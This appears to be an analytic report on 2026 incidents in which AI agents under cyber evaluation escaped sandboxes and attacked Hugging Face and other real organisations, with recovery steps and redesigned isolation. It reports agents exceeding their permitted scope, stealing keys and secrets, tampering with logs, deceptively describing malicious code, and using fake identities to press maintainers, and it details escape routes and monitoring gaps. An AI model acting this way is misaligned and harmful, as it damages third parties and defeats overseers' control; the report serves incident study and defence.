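OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also removed some figures, including the size of the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Because readers can't check the redactions, the findings deserve more trust than a company's account of itself but less than those of an investigator with full control over publication.

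Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in describing a malicious code change as routine. The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

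This affects some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board comes largely from a simple text search and is fairly reliable. The count of 700 attackers depends on which agents a model classified as taking part, and the findings about motives depend on how a model interpreted reasoning that people also found hard to interpret. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is among the least certain, because a sympathetic reader could overlook such attempts.

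The closing date also left out 19 July, when agents regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left in the registry. OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators the next day, by which time agents may have had enough access to alter it. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

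## Stopping the agents and restoring trusted systems, July 2026

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't yet know they were its own and was still running ExploitGym six days later. On the morning of 13 July, agents had also used another unknown flaw to run code inside the rebuilt registry and steal its signing key. The registry uses this key to sign tokens, the digital passes it issues to users who log in, and it accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone with the key can therefore make an administrator's token at any time, without an account or password.

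Earlier agents had left the key material in a part of the registry's cache that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. They had also left the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents in a new run found all of this and became administrators again. These agents ran on a different internal model, which belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model, but had different later training.

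### The clock on 19 July

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related requests connected with the registry | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen build-pipeline tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents control a host machine underneath the registry's containers | 3 h 56 min |
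| 16:35 | Agents start a highly privileged program in the cluster; soon afterwards, another gives them access to a copy of a server's disk | 4 h 32 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a registry administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its task in the intended way | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

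The agents took the 956 secrets from the secrets store, the last node in the earlier example graph. The secrets included the registry's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the monitoring, but the sensor credentials might have helped them do so. The agents also created load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to servers. These may have exposed part of the environment to outsiders.

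Agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to take over the host machine, so an up-to-date kernel would probably have prevented this step.

According to OpenAI's list of events, someone deleted the agents' privileged programs and disks at 17:11. OpenAI doesn't say who. Responders didn't begin stopping runs until 26 minutes later, so the agents may have done it themselves. If so, they also removed some of the evidence.

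The alert came before every theft in the table, so the losses after 12:03 were mainly a problem of response. The time an intruder has can be divided into three parts:

$$T_{\text{exposure}} = T_{\text{alert}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{halt}}$$

Agents can act during three periods, which run from the start of the intrusion to the alert, from the alert to the decision to stop, and from that decision until the last run has ended. OpenAI doesn't say when the intrusion began that day, but the second and third periods together took at least 334 minutes. An earlier alert only helps if responders also stop the agents earlier. If the tool had raised the alert at 11:03 and responders had still begun at 17:37, the agents would have had just as long to do the same damage.

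The agents' speed made this delay more serious. Investigators recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. That is about 320 an hour. OpenAI has not published a count for 19 July, but at the same pace agents would have carried out about 1,780 actions between the alert and the first stop.

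OpenAI doesn't explain the delay. The alert didn't identify ExploitGym as the source, and staff made that connection later. The alert also came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A stop within two hours of the alert would have come before every later entry in the table. OpenAI has since begun building tools that halt whole types of evaluation at once.

Stopping the runs did not end the agents' access either. The administrator account created at 16:48 still existed more than seven hours after responders began stopping runs, and another run with the password could have used it.

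### The recovery in order

Responders first stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six pods that agents had created (a pod is a small group of containers that a cluster runs as a unit). They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI removed the message board deliberately this time, unlike in the first rebuild.

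Responders then reimaged the worker machines they knew agents had compromised, overwriting each one with a clean copy of its operating system. They also began a full rebuild of the cluster, along with the cloud service that managed it, its database and its storage. Deleting suspicious programs would not have been enough, because an agent that controls a machine's kernel can change what that machine shows to anyone inspecting it.

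OpenAI also initially denied all outbound network access. It blocked the research environment from using the registry, through which agents had sent messages and reached the internet, and later removed the registry from that environment. After the first takeover, OpenAI had closed particular routes through the registry but kept the connection.

The models took longer to shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using models in the persistent model's family were off, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the persistent model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI's first list of copies was evidently incomplete. An organisation withdrawing a model needs a list of every copy and where it runs.

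OpenAI moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their old locations and began replacing the encryption keys that protected them. Only withdrawing the model dealt directly with what it had learned in training. It isn't clear whether the model that reused the stolen key on 19 July was among those withdrawn.

OpenAI approved models for one workload at a time, with restrictions on the environment, network and prompt, and with monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and lower-risk cyber evaluations needed separate approval. This approach is slower than reopening everything together, but it limits the damage if a repair fails. In early July, OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations with the new registry still connected, and agents were on the internet within a day.

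### Why removing the accounts was not enough

Removing the 22 accounts would have achieved little if the stolen key had still worked, because the agents could have used it to make a new administrator token within moments. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running in the registry, since they could return at any time. A search for malicious programs could therefore have found nothing while the agents still had access to the registry.

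OpenAI didn't know about the theft, so it didn't try to clean the registry between 13 and 19 July. Although no clean-up failed here, the episode shows that an ordinary one would have missed the files that let a model reuse the key. The model only needed to find those files, and didn't need to have learned anything from the earlier attack.

Responders can't see everything the agents did, so a safe recovery has to start from what the agents could have done. In the worst case, agents that controlled a system know every secret they could read and have changed every file they could write. The only remedy for the exposed secrets is to revoke them. Responders also need to check every file the agents could have changed against a record that was out of the agents' reach, or replace it with a copy that was.

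One secret may also open a system that holds others. Let $K_0$ be the credentials that agents could read at the start, and let $S(K)$ be all the credentials stored in systems that the set $K$ opens. The set to replace then grows in steps:

$$K_{i+1} = K_i \cup S(K_i)$$

Responders repeat the step until the set stops growing. On 19 July, for example, cloud credentials opened the secrets store, which held the registry's master keys. Replacing only the cloud credentials would have left those master keys in use. OpenAI's published recovery steps don't mention replacing the 956 secrets, although OpenAI presumably replaced them.

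The table applies this reasoning to what responders have to restore.

| Item | Recovery rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Replace them before deleting accounts, and reject everything the old keys signed | An old key can create new administrators |
| Other credentials | Replace all that agents could have read, even without evidence of theft, and test that the old ones fail | Records rarely show every theft |
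| Accounts | Compare them with a list from before the intrusion and delete any that don't belong | Agents may have created several |
| Caches | Empty them and fetch the contents again from the original sources | They may hold altered software, messages or keys |
| Stored files | Check them against an outside record or restore an earlier copy | Agents may have changed files without leaving a trace |

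Responders must do all this after stopping the runs and closing the network connections. If they install a new signing key while an agent still controls the server, the agent can read that key too. They should also copy the caches and files to isolated storage before clearing them, because investigators will need the evidence.

Hugging Face's investigation supports replacing credentials even without evidence of theft. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, the rest would have remained valid.

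Deleting the stolen files wouldn't have helped either, because other people already had copies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a threat-intelligence firm, reports that the firm had found two public repositories where agents stored material during the attack. The firm catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files that were largely intact. The objects covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted more than four days.

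### Deciding whether stored software can be trusted

Starting on 9 July, agents used a registry flaw to store their own container image under a trusted name, so that the test system would load it onto the computer they were supposed to attack. This would have given them control of the target, and with it the answer to their task. If the test system had created or restarted such a target, it could have fetched the substitute image and run it automatically.

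OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the image. How reassuring this is depends on whether the records would have shown it. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that a workload ran the image, and let $d$ be the chance that the records would show this if it had happened. If the records show nothing, the remaining chance is

$$P = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

As an illustration, if $p = 10\%$, records that would reveal 99% of such cases reduce the chance to about 0.1%, while records that would reveal only half reduce it to 5.3%.

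OpenAI doesn't say which records it checked. The registry's download log would be weak evidence, because agents had administrator rights over the registry on 13 and 19 July. Logs from the machines that start containers would be better, as long as agents didn't also control those machines. If responders rebuild every machine that could have fetched the image, they depend less on the logs being accurate.

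The stored software still needs checking. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an earlier flaw in Artifactory, numbered in 2024, that could also have let an attacker plant false contents in its cache. Organisations have five main ways to check or replace software after such an attack.

| Method | What success proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash somebody recorded | Whether the original file was safe |
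| Signature | Someone with the signing key signed exactly this file | Whether that person was the rightful owner |
| Provenance record | The build system states which source it used and how it built the file | Whether the build system was honest |
| Reproducible build | Separate builders get the same file from the same source | Whether the source and shared tools are safe |
| Rebuild from a known point | The new system contains nothing taken from later copies | Whether the intrusion began earlier |

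A content hash is a short code calculated from every bit of a file. The common SHA-256 method gives a 256-bit code, so an unrelated file has about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of matching. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

A hash identifies one exact set of contents, while the contents behind a name such as "trusted image, latest version" can change. If OpenAI's test system had requested the image by a hash recorded beforehand, the software that starts containers should have rejected the substitute. The recorded hashes must be stored where the agents can't write, or the agents could change both the image and its hash.

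A signature also shows which key signed a file. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. This protects against a registry that supplies the wrong file, but not against theft of the private key. The registry's login tokens had the same weakness, and the agents' forged tokens passed the check because their signatures were genuine. After a key theft, a valid signature is useful only if an independent record shows that it was made before the theft.

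Provenance records link a file to its source and build. The SLSA framework sets three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the code it builds. Level 3 rules out connections like Cline's shared cache, through which one job could alter another's release.

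On 19 July, agents stole tokens for the build pipeline of OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI doesn't report that they altered any builds. But an intruder who controls a build service may be able to produce a false provenance record with a valid signature, so a careful responder would distrust provenance records made after the theft until someone had checked the pipeline.

Reproducible builds reduce this dependence on one service. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Developers first have to remove small differences between builds, such as recorded build times. Two organisations can then build the software separately and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, one build may have been altered, or the process wasn't fully reproducible. A match is strong evidence that neither build system added anything, unless both used the same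 tampered compiler, as in Thompson's argument.

Rebuilding avoids having to judge each file, but it requires choosing a date to rebuild from. For OpenAI's packages, the obvious date of 6 July, when the new registry came online, may be too late, because agents had been administrators of the old registry since the evening of 26 June and could have altered packages there. Machines that installed software from it between then and its removal on 5 July could still have bad copies. A careful organisation would use copies from before 26 June, or, to be even safer, from before 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the registry. OpenAI hasn't published the date it chose.

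Restoring to an earlier date discards more legitimate work. Packages from public registries are easy to replace, because the organisation can download them again and check their hashes. Software that its own staff have written since that date is harder to replace, and the organisation may need to review it line by line before rebuilding it.

### Hugging Face's recovery

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same break-in without knowing it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's registry in its own investigation.

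Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the break-in through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, which connected several signals. The company's later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes a slower detection. According to noze's summary, several security tools had produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised their severity in time to reveal the attack while it was under way.

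Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was nearly 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Like OpenAI, Hugging Face responded slowly to early signals, though its signals were scattered across several tools. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The company closed the two weaknesses in its data-processing system that had let the agents in. It then removed the agents' access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. This response was close to the recovery rule above, which is to treat anything exposed as stolen.

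The agents apparently destroyed little data that needed restoring. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the report, said that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. Most of the agents' actions also failed. Recovery therefore mainly meant finding out what the agents had read and what they could have changed.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that, while stopping the attack, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. They then matched these logs to records from Hugging Face's own systems. This comparison matters because agents controlled the computer that held the logs, and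 some agents at OpenAI had tried to tamper with their outputs and logs. The reconstruction includes only the actions that investigators could recover.

Reading all this by hand would have been impractical. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. According to noze, these models were Claude Opus and Fable. The filters could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

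Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, stolen credentials and attack data also stayed inside the company. It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, which seems sensible because responders have no time to compare models during an intrusion. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The filters may well stop some attackers, but defenders need an alternative.

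The review of the company's own software found that its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. According to noze, the review also found no unauthorised changes to the company's code. OpenAI reports that agents did modify a private repository. Both accounts could be right if the review covered only code that remained, because the modified branch no longer existed.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to publish one. Matching hashes support Hugging Face's conclusion about the software it had released, but they can't rule out that someone copied the source code. OpenAI confirms that agents downloaded four private repositories.

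### JFrog's patches

JFrog fixed the registry flaws by releasing version 7.161 of Artifactory. It updated its cloud service itself and told customers who run their own copies, as OpenAI did, to install the new version. The release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff, as Willison (2026) noted.

Attackers could combine several of these flaws into a critical attack if the registry allowed anonymous access, meaning use without a login. JFrog turns this off by default and advises against it on live systems, according to a summary of the release notes by ToolsLib (2026). Agents could read the leftover key anonymously, so at least part of OpenAI's rebuilt registry allowed such access. OpenAI doesn't say when or why it was turned on. The company had removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and anonymous access would have been a simple way to let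 them keep installing packages. If that was the reason, removing the shared login helped make the next attack possible.

In an update on 5 August, JFrog called the speed of repair the leading factor in security and said that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, without specifying which event it meant. Quick patches matter to other customers, who could face the same attacks. But agents found a new flaw soon after OpenAI had blocked the first, and on 19 July they used a genuine key that a software update alone would not have replaced.

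## Other laboratories' incidents and the dispute over the cause, July to October 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It found that its models had also broken into real companies' systems. These models already had an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get online.

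Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's instructions told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

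In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training and found no others as serious.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website in another of Irregular's tests. According to Axios, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

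The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents used that access against real people. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Boundary the testers assumed | Actual fault | What the agent did | What stopped it |
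|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No internet access | Open connection; the agent's command for giving up did not work | Took administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | No internet access | Open connection; the fictional target shared a real company's name | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
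| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | No internet access | Open connection; a document in the test named a package that nobody had registered | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 systems | The public registry removed the package; the run later timed out |
| Anthropic: internal research model | No internet access | Open connection; the target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into another company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
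| OpenAI: model tested by Irregular | No internet access | Open connection; the fictional target's name matched a real web address | Broke into the website and used credentials it found | Not stated by OpenAI |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents would attack only a simulated network | Unrestricted internet access, with no monitoring built for the test | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | A reviewer refused the malicious code; staff ended the runs after a security alert |

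The Mythos 5 case involved the most effort by an agent. To publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, the agent had to register with an email address. Most email providers required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It eventually found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for less than an hour.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware, which makes the number less alarming. But one company's scanner leaked its own credentials to the package, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database. Like an agent, the scanner needed a sandbox with no useful credentials in it.

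### The Institute's 122 runs

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These are small numbers from one unusual set-up, and AISI doesn't claim to know how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

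On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and had gone undetected for nearly all of the time it lasted. At OpenAI on 19 July, by contrast, most of the known losses came after the alert.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. Agents can therefore pass instructions and credentials to each other without a shared internal server. Separate registries would not have prevented this, because every run could read and write on the same public website.

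In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. That resembles the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test, but it can't fully explain the behaviour, which AISI also saw in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

### The September simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI recreated a similar situation in a closed simulation to study the behaviour under controlled conditions. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It published the result on 28 September.

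According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra then proposed attacking software outside the test's scope. It wrote malicious code, created false identities, and first sent harmless contributions to build trust. Other false identities posted supporting comments until the simulated reviewer approved the code.

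Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An organisation that relies on agents asking first should make sure they treat silence or an automated reply as a refusal.

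The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also found it much less likely to take destructive actions in browsing and office work.

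Both findings could be true. They cover different work, and a completed attack takes ability as well as willingness:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted})$$

Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 50% of runs and completed one attempt in eight. It would then complete an attack in about 6.3% of runs. If Astra attempted an attack in 40% of runs and completed 73% of its attempts, it would complete one in 29.2% of runs. Astra would then do more damage despite attempting fewer attacks. Ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because AISI also reports higher rates of other attack activities, including creating fake identities and posting comments from fake accounts.

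A simulation lets researchers repeat the same situation, compare models and change one instruction at a time, without hurting anyone. It is much less useful for estimating how often the behaviour would happen in the real world. The 29.2% depends partly on how easily the simulated reviewer could be fooled, and the real reviewer in July was not fooled. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently.

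Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, which makes it hard to blame them for attacking the fictional company.

This offers limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in artificial environments tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. If so, a model willing to do harm in a simulation may mistake reality for one and do real harm. AISI acknowledges that tests of this kind can reveal only the failures that someone thought to recreate.

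### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that organisations put agents trained to hack into environments that weren't properly closed. In Irregular's tests, the agents could reach the internet without defeating any control. In Anthropic's first three cases, they then broke into companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. AISI used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except this one. Willison wrote that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the people running the test.

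Anthropic took nearly this view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. An agent that is told to attack, and falsely assured that nothing around it is real, is likely to attack whatever it can reach. Known security practice also has the advantage that an engineer can check whether a connection is open, whereas Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave as it did.

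OpenAI accepts that its security failed but argues that its models also misbehaved. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. On this view, the open path explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked third parties.

By September, Anthropic had moved towards this position. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. It had since replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from various points, altering the evidence to see whether the agent acted differently.

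Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly said that it was seeing output from real systems after only about 1% of its actions. In replays of the point where the agent was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged that this might be true from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead at about the same rate, in roughly 45% of replays. Only a flat statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

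Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, but doesn't claim that the agent was consciously lying. The agent was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came as a private note that operators would not read (27% against 13%), which suggests that its stated confidence wasn't based only on the evidence. Results from tools for interpreting a model's internal activity suggested that the agent may have had doubts it didn't state, but these tools can produce false information, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

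A decision during training probably contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. It is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this practice averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

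All this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and Claude models did much of the grading. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, whose researchers had also examined OpenAI's incident.

Some people see the incidents as an early sign of a wider loss of control. Their best argument is that if the harm from familiar faults grows with a model's ability, people could lose control of an agent that has no aim beyond finishing its task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same faults before, for instance when a model reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation. In the summer's incidents, agents worked for 10 to 34 hours against real systems. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In late September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the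 country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, as Help Net Security reported.

The evidence that agents sought control for its own sake is weak. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack the institute. But Anthropic's findings cover only its own incidents. In AISI's runs, the same model, Mythos 5, left notes for other agents and disguised what it had done. Anthropic has said it will assess the transcripts of those runs separately.

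### Whether standard isolation would have held

Anthropic says the incidents in Irregular's tests would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Only Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got online through the machines they had been asked to attack, and Mythos 5 used credentials it had found inside the test. In those cases, a tester who tried to open a web page from the agent's own machine might well have seen the attempt fail and concluded that the test was sealed. Because of this transitive reach, a check for isolation has to start from every machine that the agent could take over.

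At AISI, a list of approved download sites would have stopped the traffic through Tor and the messages sent through a file-transfer service. It might not have stopped the attempt on the open-source project. The list would probably have included GitHub, because many security tools are hosted there, and someone who can download from GitHub can usually also create an account and propose changes. Anthropic had learned the same thing from Cowork's allowlist. To prevent such an attempt, the agents would have needed a download service that could only fetch files.

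OpenAI's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that known practice is enough. Most companies would have considered its internal mirrors and outbound controls standard isolation, yet agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A separate registry with no internet connection would probably have contained them. Such separation is part of known practice, but few organisations apply it that strictly.

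Evidence from December suggests that ordinary defences are also becoming less effective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had no deliberate weaknesses and that AISI had hardened with help from a security firm. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take control of the network, but GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run.

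| Model | Median time to take control | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was monitoring it, one important Windows protection was off, and its software updates dated from before September. A company network also differs from a sandbox because it has to let people work. The result matters here mainly because a defence that had stopped one model every time failed against its successors, so testing a sandbox with one model gives only weak evidence of whether it will contain the next.

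AISI also found a mistake in the configuration of the network's router, which had let the models contact protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Specialists had built the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its design. Misconfigurations are common, and an agent that works for 40 hours has plenty of time to come across one.

### Whether a better-behaved model would have stopped

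Anthropic's research model did stop, and in July the company offered this as grounds for cautious optimism. Anthropic later ran replays from the moment when the agent recognised a real company, allowing it up to ten more actions. The research model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. Mythos 5.1, the best of the other models Anthropic tried, backed off in about 14%.

An agent with a low chance of stopping in any ten actions could still stop fairly soon. If each further block of ten actions carried the same independent 5.5% chance, the agent would more likely than not have stopped after 13 blocks, or about 130 actions. Even that many actions could do a lot of damage to a company that never agreed to take part. But the decisions may not be independent, because an agent that has settled on a reason to continue may keep using it. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

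Giving the model a way to give up worked much better. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work, and it attacked an outside company only after the first attempt failed. A working exit might therefore have prevented two of Anthropic's four incidents with little extra work, and without a stronger sandbox or a better model.

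Clear limits on scope also helped. None of Anthropic's four prompts said which systems the agent could attack. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading, while a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The effect faded quickly with Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns had passed since the reminder. A rule stated only at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little influence by the end.

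OpenAI reports the largest effect. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research with the instructions and scaffolding of its public products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI attributes this figure to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it isn't clear whether both had this effect. OpenAI hasn't published the rates.

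If the figure is correct, much of the behaviour depended on how OpenAI had set up the model, and OpenAI could have reduced it without retraining. But even a 100-fold reduction could still leave some attacks across many runs. If half of all runs attacked something out of scope under the research instructions, 0.5% would do so under the public ones. In 1,200 runs under the public instructions, about the number of agents on OpenAI's message board, an average of six would still attack something out of scope. If the runs were independent, the chance that none did would be about 0.2%.

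The test also can't show whether agents keep following good instructions when they interact with other agents. In July, many agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Better behaviour would have made each intrusion less likely and given responders more time, but it probably would not have prevented the first intrusion, because thousands of runs shared the same way out.

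## Isolation redesigned in independent layers, August to December 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents had to defeat only one system, the package registry, to get from their sandboxes to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new design aims to stop an agent that takes over one workload, or one service supporting it, from reaching the internet or other internal networks through that alone. In the directed graph from the first section, every path from a sandbox to the internet would have to cross at least two controls, and defeating one must not help the agent defeat another.

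### The parts of the design

High-risk and untrusted code now has to run inside virtual machines, each with its own kernel. On 19 July, agents inside a registry container took over its host by using a flaw in the kernel that the container and host shared. They would have needed a second flaw to take over the host from inside a virtual machine.

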